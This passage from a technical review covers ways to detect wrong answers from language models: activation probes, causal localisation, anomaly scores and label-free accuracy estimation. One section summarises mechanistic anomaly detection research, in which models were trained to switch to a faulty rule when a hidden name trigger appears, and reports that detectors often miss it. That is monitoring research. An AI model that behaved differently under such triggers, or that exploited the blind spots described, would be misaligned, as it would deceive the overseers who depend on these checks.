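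The researchers attribute this transfer largely to the methods detecting which problems the model tends to fail. Their clearest evidence comes from the language shift, where every method they tried had an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.81 across all programs but only 0.58 to 0.64 among programs for the same problem. Probes transferred between benchmarks also had little advantage over a score that needs no training, the probability that Qwen3-Coder assigned to "Yes" when asked if its program was correct. This score had an AUROC of 0.65 on BigCodeBench and 0.82 on LiveCodeBench, where a probe trained on BigCodeBench had only 0.70. In ProbeDrift, sequence probability also beat probes trained on other data for short answers.

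### The model's own opinion

Even when a probe distinguishes answers to the same question, it may respond to whether the model accepts an answer rather than whether the answer is right. The two usually agree. If a model accepts 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, the average difference in activations between right and wrong answers includes half the difference between accepted and rejected ones. A probe fitted to right and wrong answers would then partly measure acceptance, even if the training data didn't record which answers the model accepted.

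*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) tested this on answers where the model's opinion conflicts with the answer's actual correctness. Four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered mathematics problems and questions about actors in films. For each question, Lu picked one right and one wrong answer, recorded the activations, and then asked the model whether each answer was correct. Lu used only the confident judgements.

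Suppose a model accepts the wrong answer "Leipzig" and rejects the right answer "Halle". A probe should rank "Halle" higher if it measures correctness and "Leipzig" higher if it measures the model's opinion. Lu computed the average difference in activations between right and wrong answers in one subject, then used that direction to rank answers the model had misjudged in the other. In all eight combinations of model and subject, wrong answers that the model accepted tended to rank above right answers that it rejected, with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.87. Question difficulty is unlikely to be the cause, because each question contributed one right and one wrong answer to the direction.

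Lu then computed a direction for correctness that weighted accepted and rejected answers equally. It did no better in a new subject, with an AUROC for correctness of only 0.17 to 0.44 on the conflicting answers. The corresponding direction for the model's opinion predicted that opinion in the new subject with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.93.

These results don't show how often probes fail on ordinary answers, because Lu selected cases of conflict. They also come from probes built from simple averages of activations, and a probe trained another way might do better. But asking the model won't catch a wrong answer that it accepts. Self-consistent errors may pose the same problem, since the probe Tan and colleagues tested also detected them less well than other errors.

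### Finding the activations that control a verdict

Campos and colleagues also tried to predict when the model would correctly judge its own program. After writing a program, the model answered "Yes" or "No" when asked whether the program was correct. This *verdict* is right if the model accepts a working program or rejects a broken one. The verdicts were unreliable, with an accuracy of 57 to 74% when working and broken programs are weighted equally. An operator could use a score that identified untrustworthy verdicts to decide when to run the tests.

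To do this, the researchers adapted *causal localisation*, which finds the part of the activations that controls the verdict. It resembles a debugging test in which a programmer runs the same program on two inputs, pauses both runs, copies one variable from the second run into the first, and resumes the first. If the first run then produces the second run's output, the copied variable controls the output.

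A language model has no named variables, and the information behind a verdict may be spread over thousands of numbers. A training procedure therefore searches for a few directions along which a swap changes the verdict. If the columns of a matrix R hold these directions, the swap is

h_new = h_base + RRᵀ(h_source − h_base)

where h_base and h_source are the activations for two different programs. The swap replaces the base's values along the chosen directions with the source's and leaves everything else alone. For example, if activations consisted of two numbers and R picked out the first, swapping from (−1, 3) into (2, 5) would give (−1, 5). Training adjusts R until the model gives the source program's verdict on the base program.

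Campos and colleagues used six directions, found with programs that the model had judged correctly. They then tested two scores. One is a small probe on the six values, which rates a verdict as more trustworthy the more clearly those values indicate "Yes" or "No". The other inserts the values into 16 other programs' activations and measures how consistently the verdict carries over. The table shows AUROCs for whether the verdict was right:

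| Score | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the verdict | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Probe on the six values | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Swapping into other programs | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.69 |

With Qwen3-Coder, the probe on the six values did best in a new language. It beat the best non-causal score for each pair of languages by an average of 0.042 (±0.021). Probes on six random directions scored 0.48 to 0.61, so having only six values doesn't explain this result. With gpt-oss, neither causal score had a statistically clear lead. Qwen3-Coder's gain came mainly from identifying problems on which its verdicts were unreliable. Within problems, all its trained scores had an AUROC of about 0.62.

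Changing the benchmark reduced performance more. When the researchers trained on LiveCodeBench and tested on BigCodeBench, all three trained scores for Qwen3-Coder fell below 0.5.

In gpt-oss, directions can also control a verdict without indicating whether it is right. In some layers, swaps produced the intended verdict 91 to 95% of the time, but a probe on those directions did no better in a new language than a probe on random directions. This makes sense if the directions encode only "Yes" or "No", since a mistaken "Yes" can look the same as a correct one.

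### Detecting a mistake and predicting its effect

A probe may also respond to a mistake in the text the model is working from. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, tested whether detecting such a mistake helps predict a wrong final answer. They generated 1,400 worked solutions from 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps. In 900 of the solutions, they planted a wrong result in one step and calculated later steps from it. Some planted results were off by one, some were ten times too large, and others came from using the wrong operation, unit or percentage.

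The researchers trained linear probes to tell traces with a planted error from clean ones. They then took only the traces with errors and tested whether the same score was higher when the error had spoiled the final answer. A case counted as spoiled if the model got the problem right with the clean trace and wrong with the altered one. These are the AUROCs for five model variants:

| Model | Detecting the planted error | Predicting a spoiled answer |
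|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.985 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.993 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.994 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 4B, without reasoning | 0.990 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 4B, with reasoning | 0.989 | 0.50 |

A score can pass the first test and fail the second because the tests compare different traces. Suppose the probe scores every clean trace near 0.1 and every trace with an error near 0.9. It then separates the two groups perfectly. The second test includes only the traces with errors, which all score about 0.9 whether or not the model recovers, so the AUROC is about 0.5.

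Goel and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that a persistent signal would predict failure better than a brief one. They compared the highest probe score in a trace with the share of steps where the score exceeded an alarm threshold. Neither measure separated spoiled answers from the others in any model, which refuted the hypothesis.

Detection stayed almost as good on problems left out of training, and it remained above 0.91 for any type of error left out, so the probes weren't just recognising particular problems or types of error. To correct the error, a program had the model redo the previous step. The probe then raised an alarm on only 32 to 39% of the traces, down from 96 to 100%, but the model did not get more final answers right.

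The researchers trained the probe to find planted errors and then used it to predict spoiled answers. A probe trained on spoiled answers might do better, so this experiment doesn't show that activations contain no information about the final answer. The second test may also be weaker than it looks because, by the paper's formula, the traces that don't count as spoiled include problems the model gets wrong even without the planted error. The four variants without reasoning solved only 23 to 31% of the clean problems, so these problems could make up much of the comparison group. Planted errors may also be easier to detect than a model's own, since the model would often not have written them.

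### Which failures does a probe miss?

Wrong answers differ in whether another attempt would help. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, measured this for Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems. They cut each failed solution off at many points, had the model continue from each one, usually eight times, and recorded how often it reached the right answer. If V_t is the success rate from step t, the best rate still available from there on is

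V*_t = max V_s over all s ≥ t

A step counts as recoverable if V*_t is above 0.1. This gives three types of failure, shown here with the 8-billion-parameter model's figures:

| Type of failure | Definition | Share of failures | Missed by the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | Not recoverable even from the start | 53% | 80% |
| PIT | Recoverable at first, then not after a certain step | 38% | 81% |
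| Near miss | Recoverable at every tested point | 9% | 47% |

The probe was a small network trained to predict whether final answers were right. A miss is a wrong answer that the probe gave at least a 50% chance of being right. The probe was well calibrated overall because most of the model's answers were right, but it missed most of the failures that a fresh continuation from the end of the solution wouldn't fix. The pattern was similar but weaker in the smaller model, with miss rates of 72%, 71% and 49%.

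Difficulty alone doesn't explain this pattern, since a probe that responded only to difficulty should catch capability gaps most often. One possible explanation is that a model settles firmly on a wrong answer in the first two types, so its activations resemble those for a right answer.

The order of the miss rates depends on how the probe is trained, though. The researchers trained a second probe on the same activations, using the measured success rates as the target for failed solutions. The first probe gave a randomly chosen PIT a higher chance of being right than a randomly chosen near miss 76% of the time, while the second did so 40% of the time. The two probes also differed in other parts of their training, so the new target may not be the only reason for the drop.

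Much of the first probe's accuracy could also have come from the text of the written solution. The probe detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.81 in both models. A classifier using eleven features of that text, such as its length and how often the model checked its work, reached 0.77 to 0.78.

Probes also had trouble finding the step at which a PIT became unrecoverable. In the smaller model, a probe trained to find this step came within two steps of it 46% of the time. A rule that always guessed a fixed fraction of the way through the solution did so 47% of the time, and the probe didn't beat it in any of ten runs. Averaging five probes slightly beat the rule in one of two versions. The labels may limit how well any probe can do, because the researchers located each unrecoverable step using only 8 or 16 continuations at about every second step. For about half of the solutions, they had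 also recorded the final step's activations before that step began.

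## Do unusual activations mean the output is wrong?

Unusual activations are a sign of error only when a model fails much more often on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. A model can answer unfamiliar questions correctly and still make mistakes on familiar ones, and an unfamiliar input can produce ordinary activations. In tests on language models, distance from trusted activations, used alone, has been one of the weakest predictors of wrong answers.

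### Measuring how unusual activations are

The most common anomaly score is the Mahalanobis distance, which Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed in 2018 for detecting unfamiliar images. It takes four steps:

1. Run the model on trusted data and record its activations at a chosen layer.
2. Compute their mean μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each number varies and which numbers vary together.
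3. For a new input with activations h, compute D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ).
4. Raise an alarm if D² exceeds a threshold, such as the value that 95% of other trusted inputs stay below.

Suppose activations consisted of two numbers, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the trusted data. Their covariance is 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. The formula then becomes

D² = (h₁² − 1.6 h₁h₂ + h₂²) / 0.36

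The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance, but D² is 1.1 for the first and 10 for the second because the second does not fit the usual pattern.

Each token has thousands of activations. If there are fewer trusted examples than activations, Σ has no inverse, so researchers often reduce the number of dimensions first. Robust density estimation does this and also limits the influence of outliers on Σ. The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to a broad background dataset, so an input scores high only if it is further from the trusted data than from text in general.

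Other scores don't assume that trusted activations form a single oval cloud. A nearest-neighbour score is the distance from an activation to the closest trusted examples. The local outlier factor compares how crowded the area around a point is with the areas around its neighbours. A normalising flow is a network that computes how probable activations are by learning a reversible mapping from them to a simple distribution.

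### Familiar and wrong, unfamiliar and right

Suppose the trusted data are English questions about composers and the score measures familiarity perfectly. A question in Icelandic would then get a high score, whatever the answer:

| Question about Handel | Answer "Halle" (right) | Answer "Leipzig" (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| In English (familiar) | Low score, correctly accepted | Low score, missed error |
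| In Icelandic (unfamiliar) | High score, false alarm | High score, detected error |

Two 2022 papers on image classifiers distinguish unfamiliar inputs from inputs the model gets wrong. Jaeger and colleagues argued that detectors should be graded on how well they catch the classifier's errors. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, defined a model's scope as the set of inputs the model classifies correctly. This scope depends on the model, whereas a definition of familiar data depends only on the task and the training set.

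Guérin and colleagues then tested how many errors a perfect novelty detector would catch, using 27 unfamiliar datasets and two classifiers. They simulated the detector by using the known origin of each image to reject every unfamiliar image and accept every familiar one. When the unfamiliar images showed new classes of object, every answer about them was wrong by definition, so the detector raised no false alarms. It still missed more than 7% of all errors in most of these tests, because the classifiers also made mistakes on familiar images. It missed more when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of known objects.

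The share of errors that a novelty detector catches depends heavily on how common unfamiliar inputs are. One of the classifiers was right on 93.7% of familiar images. If half of all images showed new classes, a perfect novelty detector would catch 94% of the classifier's errors. If only one image in a hundred did, the same detector would catch 14%, because most errors would then be on familiar images.

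Altered images also cause false alarms. When the researchers brightened the test images by a factor of two, that classifier was still right on 80.4% of them. A detector that rejected all the brightened images would discard about four right answers for each wrong one.

Choosing the trusted data more carefully can reduce the mismatch slightly. The same classifier got 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong, and fitting a detector to all 50,000 treats those errors as examples of normal operation. Guérin and colleagues removed such images before fitting a simple detector that draws a box around the training activations. The average share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%, and the share of alarms that were correct barely changed.

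Jaeger and colleagues compared real detectors across many kinds of shift, measuring the error rate among the answers kept, averaged over all possible thresholds. One test on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, used unseen kinds of object from known categories. The average error rate was 15.8% with the Mahalanobis distance and 7.0% with the classifier's highest output probability. When the new images came from another collection with entirely new categories, the Mahalanobis distance did better, with 22.2% against 25.5%. Distance-based and other novelty scores had an advantage mainly on such new categories, while output probability was best or close to best elsewhere.

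### Unfamiliar inputs with ordinary activations

The score often can't even recognise unfamiliar inputs, as Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) show in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a classifier on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks until it was 95% accurate, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. The classifier didn't need features that distinguish cats from dogs to tell cats from airplanes and trucks, so the dogs' activations almost entirely overlapped with the cats'.

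Every answer about a dog was wrong here because "dog" was not an option. The anomaly score therefore failed at detecting errors even though novel inputs and wrong answers coincided.

Li and colleagues measured how much of the problem lies in the activations themselves by training an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns to tell familiar examples from unfamiliar ones. A real anomaly detector has no unfamiliar examples to learn from. If even the oracle can't tell some new examples apart, the activations may not contain the information needed to separate them. They applied the oracle to four classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and three unfamiliar datasets.

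On the most difficult dataset, the oracle's remaining error (one minus its AUROC) was over 5%, even for a very large model trained on internet-scale data. The researchers call the remaining error irreducible, which is too strong, because the oracle can only combine activations linearly and a more flexible classifier might separate more of the inputs. But a detector that has never seen the unfamiliar data has a much harder task than the oracle.

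The distance can also mislead because it counts differences in directions unrelated to novelty. When Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar data to choose the most useful directions, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But directions chosen for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others. An operator who doesn't know what kind of novelty to expect can't choose the right directions in advance.

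A better model of the trusted data doesn't solve the problem either. The probability that an input x is novel depends on a ratio:

p(novel | x) / p(familiar | x) ∝ p(x | novel) / p(x | familiar)

An anomaly score estimates only the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is how likely an activation is for familiar inputs. Suppose an activation follows a bell curve centred on 0 for familiar inputs and on 2 for novel ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. A value of −3 gets a higher anomaly score than a value of 2 because it is further from the familiar mean. But the ratio is 0.0003 at −3 and 7.4 at 2, so the value of 2 is far better evidence of novelty. In one experiment on ImageNet activations, detection improved steadily as the researchers replaced the measured covariance with a cruder one that fitted the familiar data less well.

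### Combining novelty with confidence

Output confidence and anomaly scores can miss different failures, so an operator might use both. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Misclassifications to Outliers* with two thresholds. Their system accepts an answer only if the input's familiarity and the classifier's highest output probability both exceed set thresholds. They count it as a failure when the system accepts a misclassified image from a familiar class or any image from a new class.

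The table shows the failure rate among accepted answers, averaged over different levels of coverage. Lower is better. The columns can't be compared because the mix of images differs between them.

| Score | CIFAR-100, similar new classes | CIFAR-100, very different images | ImageNet, similar new classes | ImageNet, very different images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output probability | 0.203 | 0.368 | 0.241 | 0.098 |
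| Mahalanobis distance | 0.340 | 0.465 | 0.252 | 0.099 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.221 | 0.347 | 0.261 | 0.103 |
| Probability and Mahalanobis | 0.202 | 0.355 | 0.226 | 0.077 |
| Probability and nearest neighbour | 0.197 | 0.335 | 0.229 | 0.079 |

Output probability alone beat the Mahalanobis distance alone in every column, though only barely in the last. Adding either distance to output probability helped most on very different images. On ImageNet, adding the Mahalanobis distance cut the failure rate by about 20% for very different images and by 6% for similar new classes.

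These gains are optimistic because the calculation uses the test answers to pick the best pair of thresholds for each level of coverage, so adding a second score can't make the result worse. A real operator has to set the thresholds beforehand. Li, Sha and colleagues tried this with another novelty score, ReAct, choosing the thresholds on one unfamiliar dataset and applying them to another. The F1 score for accepting right answers was 0.260 with both scores together, compared with 0.244 and 0.249 for each alone. Combining the scores still helped, but using the best thresholds for the new data would have helped more, raising F1 to 0.319.

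### Distance and wrong answers in language models

Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) compared 46 scores in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, using three small open models from 2023 and four tasks, from short factual questions to summaries of supplied documents. The Mahalanobis distance and its relative version were each among the five worst scores in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task, and robust density estimation was among the five worst in seven. They say distance likely works badly because a language model has no fixed list of classes and its wrong answers come from the same process as its right ones.

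Agnimo and colleagues fitted the distances on 1,000 examples from each dataset and tested them on other examples from the same dataset, so nearly all the test questions were familiar. The results mostly concern errors on familiar questions, which an anomaly score is poorly suited to find. The results don't show how well such a score would detect errors in traffic that mixes familiar and unfamiliar questions.

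Distances can become useful after considerable changes. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, first confirmed that the plain version does badly. With activations averaged over the whole answer, the distances had a PRR close to or below zero on most datasets for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The researchers then made four changes:

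- They measured a distance for each token and averaged the distances, instead of averaging the activations first.
- They fitted the mean and covariance only on tokens from good answers, which raised the PRR by 0.2 to 0.3 on the two datasets where it helped most.
- They trained a linear formula on graded answers to combine the distances from all layers.
- They added sequence probability to the formula.

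For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, the final score had a PRR of 0.82, compared with 0.41 for sequence probability alone. On TriviaQA, the gain was small, from 0.69 to 0.70. The trained distances without sequence probability reached only 0.39 there.

At this point the score is a probe whose inputs are distances instead of raw activations. It needs graded answers and, like other probes, is weak on new data. When Vazhentsev and colleagues trained it on every dataset except the one under test, its PRR on TruthfulQA fell from 0.35 to 0.12, below the 0.28 of sequence probability. Another way of combining distances with sequence probability did better, but on five of the seven measures it was within 0.04 of sequence probability alone, so the distances may have contributed little there.

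### Detecting an unusual way of answering

Some researchers use anomaly scores to look for changes in how a model produces its answers. A model might answer honestly in most situations but follow a different rule in a few that its supervisors haven't noticed. In *mechanistic anomaly detection*, researchers try to recognise such cases from the model's internals without knowing what triggers them.

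In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from an "Alice-like" group and to use a faulty rule when it contained one from a "Bob-like" group. The questions covered subjects including arithmetic, science, city populations and the sentiment of texts.

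The trusted data contained only easy questions with Alice-like names. The test used hard questions with new Alice-like and Bob-like names. An earlier version used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed by detecting the name instead of the change of rule. Adding more names made detection harder on most tasks, so the earlier results probably depended partly on this shortcut.

The study compared two settings. *Online* detectors had only the trusted data, as they would if they had to catch the first anomaly. *Offline* detectors also had the test data, without marks showing which cases were anomalous. The best offline score, called quantum entropy, looks for directions in which the test data vary much more than the trusted data, and gives them extra weight in the distance. These are average AUROCs for telling Bob-like cases from Alice-like ones:

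| Score on activations | Setting | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum entropy | Offline | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Local outlier factor | Online | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Online | 0.82 | 0.74 |

No detector worked across all models and tasks. For Llama, the average AUROC over all detectors was 0.89 to 0.97 on the five kinds of arithmetic but 0.42 to 0.53 on the five other subjects. On three of those five, the model hadn't properly learned to use the faulty rule, so there was little to detect. It had learned the rule for populations and sentiment, but the averages there were only 0.49 and 0.53. For Mistral, the average for populations was 0.91.

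More elaborate scores did not solve this. The Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor gave results that correlated at 0.97 across datasets and layers. EleutherAI, the non-profit group behind the study, reported in a research update that applying the Mahalanobis distance to the output of a normalising flow gave almost the same results as applying it to raw activations.

Detection success depended mainly on how far apart the model's activations were for the two ways of answering. EleutherAI measured this as the squared distance between the average activations for each way of answering, divided by the total variance. The distance was smaller in Llama than in Mistral, although Llama's behaviour still clearly changed with the name. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop anomalous behaviour that matters in practice but that these methods would not reliably detect, and gave the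 work lower priority.

Even a perfect detector of the faulty rule would not reliably detect wrong answers, because the rule sometimes gives the right answer. A model that assumes German composers come from Leipzig would be wrong about Handel but right about Richard Wagner, and the detector should raise an alarm in both cases. In the experiment, the best detector for Mistral had an AUROC of 0.96 on questions where the faulty rule gave a different answer from the correct one, and 0.93 where the two answers were the same. For Llama, the figures were 0.77 and 0.81. The detectors thus identified use of the faulty rule about equally well whether or not it led to an error. The test also counts an alarm as false if the model makes an ordinary mistake on an Alice-like question.

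### When an anomaly score is useful

An anomaly score is most useful for detecting errors when unfamiliar inputs are fairly common and the model usually fails on them. Suppose a tenth of inputs are unfamiliar, and a model is wrong on 60% of those and 5% of the rest. A perfect novelty detector would send that tenth to a reviewer and catch 57% of the errors, with an AUROC for errors of 0.76. If further training reduced the error rate on unfamiliar inputs to 8%, the detector would still recognise them perfectly, but it would catch only 15% of the errors and its AUROC for errors would fall to 0.53.

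An operator can check this condition by grading a sample of answers with high anomaly scores and a sample with low ones, then comparing the error rates. If the rates are similar, the score adds review work without finding many more errors. If they differ a lot, the score can complement output confidence, especially for inputs far from the trusted data. Researchers also use anomaly scores to monitor robots, which may encounter unfamiliar surroundings.

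The score can also help when nobody yet has examples of the failure to train a probe on. Johnston and colleagues suggest using it to find unusual cases to investigate or remove from training data, when missing some of them is acceptable. People can then label the cases they find as harmless or faulty and use those labels to train a probe for that failure.

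## Can these scores estimate the error rate on new data without labels?

These scores can sometimes estimate the error rate to within a few percentage points, but only if they relate to correctness on the new data in the way the estimate assumes. That assumption can't be tested with unlabelled data alone.

### Which answers are wrong, and how many

A score can be good at identifying wrong answers but bad at estimating how many there are, or the reverse. Suppose a model gets six of ten answers right. A score that gives 0.99 to each right answer and 0.95 to each wrong one ranks them perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. But its average is 0.974, so using the average to estimate accuracy gives about 97% instead of 60%. A constant score of 0.6 would estimate the accuracy exactly but couldn't rank the answers.

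Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, found a milder version of this contrast in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. Most of the questions were about a supplied passage, and the model got 81% of them right. A linear probe ranked the answers best, with an AUROC of 0.88, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.22. The confidence the model stated when prompted ranked answers little better than chance, but its ECE was only 0.07.

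A score's average can't be further from the true accuracy than its ECE, because gaps in opposite directions cancel in the average but add up in the ECE. The average stated confidence was therefore within 7 points of the true accuracy, while the probe's average could have been off by as much as 22. Judging by its precision and recall, the probe scored about 65% of the answers above 0.5, so using that share to estimate accuracy would have given a figure 16 points too low. Recalibrating the probe on labelled answers would correct the overall level of its scores, but only for data similar to those answers.

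### Average confidence and thresholding

Two simple estimators come from research on image classifiers. *Average confidence* estimates accuracy by averaging the classifier's highest output probability over the new images. This works if the classifier is well calibrated on those images, which it often isn't.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed counting answers below a threshold instead. For a language model, the method would work like this:

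1. Take ten labelled answers with confidences of 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40. Three are wrong, those at 0.90, 0.60 and 0.40.
2. Choose a threshold with as many answers below it as there are errors. Here 0.65 works, since three answers lie below it.
3. Count how many new, unlabelled answers fall below the same threshold. If their confidences are 0.93, 0.88, 0.81, 0.72, 0.67, 0.62, 0.58, 0.51, 0.45 and 0.30, five do, so the estimated error rate is 50%.

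Average confidence would have given an estimated error rate of 35% for the new answers. The threshold method corrects for a model that is overconfident by a constant amount, because raising every confidence score equally would also raise the threshold.

In the labelled set, two of the three answers below the 0.65 threshold are wrong. The third, at 0.50, is right, but a wrong answer at 0.90 lies above the threshold, so the number of answers below the threshold still equals the number of wrong answers. The estimate for new data is correct only if there are again as many wrong answers above the threshold as right answers below it.

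Garg and colleagues tested both methods on many kinds of shift, after recalibrating each classifier on its original data. These are the average errors in the estimated accuracy, in percentage points:

| New data | Average confidence | Thresholding |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, differently collected images | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, artificially damaged images | 8.5 | 4.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 1.6 |
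| Living things, same subgroups as in training | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subgroups | 26.1 | 11.4 |

Thresholding was better in every row, but its error nearly tripled when familiar classes contained subgroups that were missing from the classifier's training data. On a similar dataset of non-living things, the error for new subgroups was 18 points.

### Why every estimator needs an assumption

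No method can avoid this kind of failure entirely. Suppose an operator asks a model a hundred questions about who currently holds various public offices. The model might get 90 right if few office-holders have changed since its training, but the same answers might include only 50 right ones if elections have replaced many of them.

The model, the questions and the operator's older labelled data are identical in both worlds, so the token probabilities, repeated samples and activations are too, apart from chance differences in sampling. An estimator has only these inputs, so it must give the same result in both worlds. An estimate of 70% is off by 20 points in each world, and any other estimate is further off in one of them. In general, the estimate must be wrong by at least half the difference between the two accuracies in at least one world.

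Garg and colleagues prove a general version of this for classifiers. Even someone with perfect knowledge of the old data and the new inputs can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if further assumptions fix how likely each label is for each new input. Anyone who knew those probabilities could also build the best possible classifier.

Adding a second model doesn't remove the problem, because its outputs would also be the same in both worlds. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that estimators relying only on the evaluated model become unreliable under shift, and adds evidence from a model that handles new subjects better. This can help if the second model makes different mistakes, but that is itself an assumption about the new data. A language model may also be unable to detect some shifts from the text. *Omitted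 Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) warns that these shifts can distort evaluations that account only for detectable ones.

Two reasonable assumptions can give different estimates from the same observations. Suppose a model checks its own answers. On old data, where its accuracy was 75%, it accepted 90% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. On new data, it accepts 55% of its answers.

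- If it still accepts the same shares of right and wrong answers, the new accuracy a satisfies 0.9a + 0.2(1 − a) = 0.55, so a is 50%.
- If accepted and rejected answers are still right as often as before (93% and 27%), the new accuracy is 0.55 × 0.93 + 0.45 × 0.27, or about 63%.

Statisticians call the first assumption label shift and the second covariate shift. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that the choice between them matters when a separate model judges the answers. In its simulations, the first type of correction stayed unbiased as accuracy changed, while most existing estimators were unbiased only if accuracy stayed the same. But the simulations kept the judge's error rates fixed. If the new questions are harder, a judge may accept a larger share of the wrong answers, and the first type of correction would be biased too.

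Despite the two-worlds argument, estimates can be accurate when the assumption is true. Garg and colleagues describe an artificial case in which a classifier relies partly on an accidental clue and only the reliability of that clue changes. They prove that, in this case, thresholding estimates the new accuracy correctly given enough data. If the range of the genuinely informative feature also shrinks, the method overestimates accuracy.

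### What agreement can establish

Some conclusions do hold in every possible world. If two programs written for the same task give different outputs for the same input, at least one of them is wrong, as long as the task has only one right output for each input. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turn this into a lower bound on the error rate. Let E be the chance that a sampled program gives the wrong output on a typical input, and I the chance that two sampled programs disagree. Two programs can disagree only if the first or the second is wrong, so

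I ≤ E + E, and therefore E ≥ I/2

If pairs of programs disagree 30% of the time, the error rate is at least 15%. There is no matching upper bound, because programs that always agree may all contain the same mistake.

The researchers tested 16 models on two sets of short programming tasks, sampling ten programs per task. Disagreement among the programs revealed 69% of the tasks with errors in one set and 66% in the other, without false alarms. Sampling fifty programs instead of ten raised the detection rate by eight percentage points. Ranking the models by how many tasks produced disagreement gave almost the same order as ranking them by how many produced errors (correlations of at least 0.92). A developer could therefore use disagreement to compare models, even though it misses about a third of the tasks with errors.

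Using agreement to estimate accuracy, rather than to set a lower bound on error, again requires an assumption. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* calibrates confidence on unlabelled questions by using self-consistency in place of correctness. The method's statistical guarantee no longer applies when the questions change. But in tests on mathematics in new languages, its ECE was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities, so its average confidence would have been fairly close to the true accuracy. The estimate would be much less accurate for a model with many self-consistent errors, because the calibration counts them as correct.

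### Estimating accuracy from entropy

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026), in *Entropy Sentinel*, estimate a language model's accuracy on a whole set of questions from its token entropy. They compute entropy at each step from the 20 most probable tokens, since many commercial services reveal no more than that. Ten numbers then summarise each answer's entropy values, including their mean, maximum, spread and several percentiles. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, uses these numbers to predict the probability P(x) that answer x is right. The estimated accuracy for a set of n answers is the average prediction:

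Â = (1/n) Σ P(x)

The researchers trained the forest on labelled answers from two science or mathematics benchmarks and tested it on eight others. They compared two training sets, one pairing easy school problems (GSM8K) with olympiad problems and the other pairing two benchmarks of medium difficulty (MATH and SciBench). The first two columns of figures show the average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points. The last column comes from a separate test on chat conversations.

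| Model | Trained on easy and hard | Trained on medium | Correlation with judge on chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 3 | 9 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 13 | 0.89 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 7 | 12 | −0.22 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 8 | 13 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8 | 13 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3 4B | 8 | 13 | 0.22 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9 | 14 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3 8B | 13 | 17 | 0.54 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 15 | 19 | 0.54 |

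With an error of 7 or 8 points, the estimates can separate an easy benchmark from a hard one but can't detect a modest drop in accuracy. The paper also reports correlations of 0.83 to 0.99 between estimated and true accuracy on the eight test benchmarks. But a constant error doesn't lower the correlation. With the medium training pair, the estimates for Gemma 3 4B had a correlation of 0.98 and were still off by 14 points on average.

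The choice of training data mattered more than the choice of classifier. Training only on LiveMathBench, where the models got about 11% of the answers right, gave a median error of 27 points. Training on the worst pair of benchmarks, both hard, gave 26. A forest trained almost entirely on failures has few correct answers to learn from, so its estimates are inaccurate on easier questions. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro chose the easy-and-hard pair in advance, but it was the best of all 45 possible pairs, with a median error of 9 points. The first column therefore shows close to the best results an operator could expect from training on two of these benchmarks.

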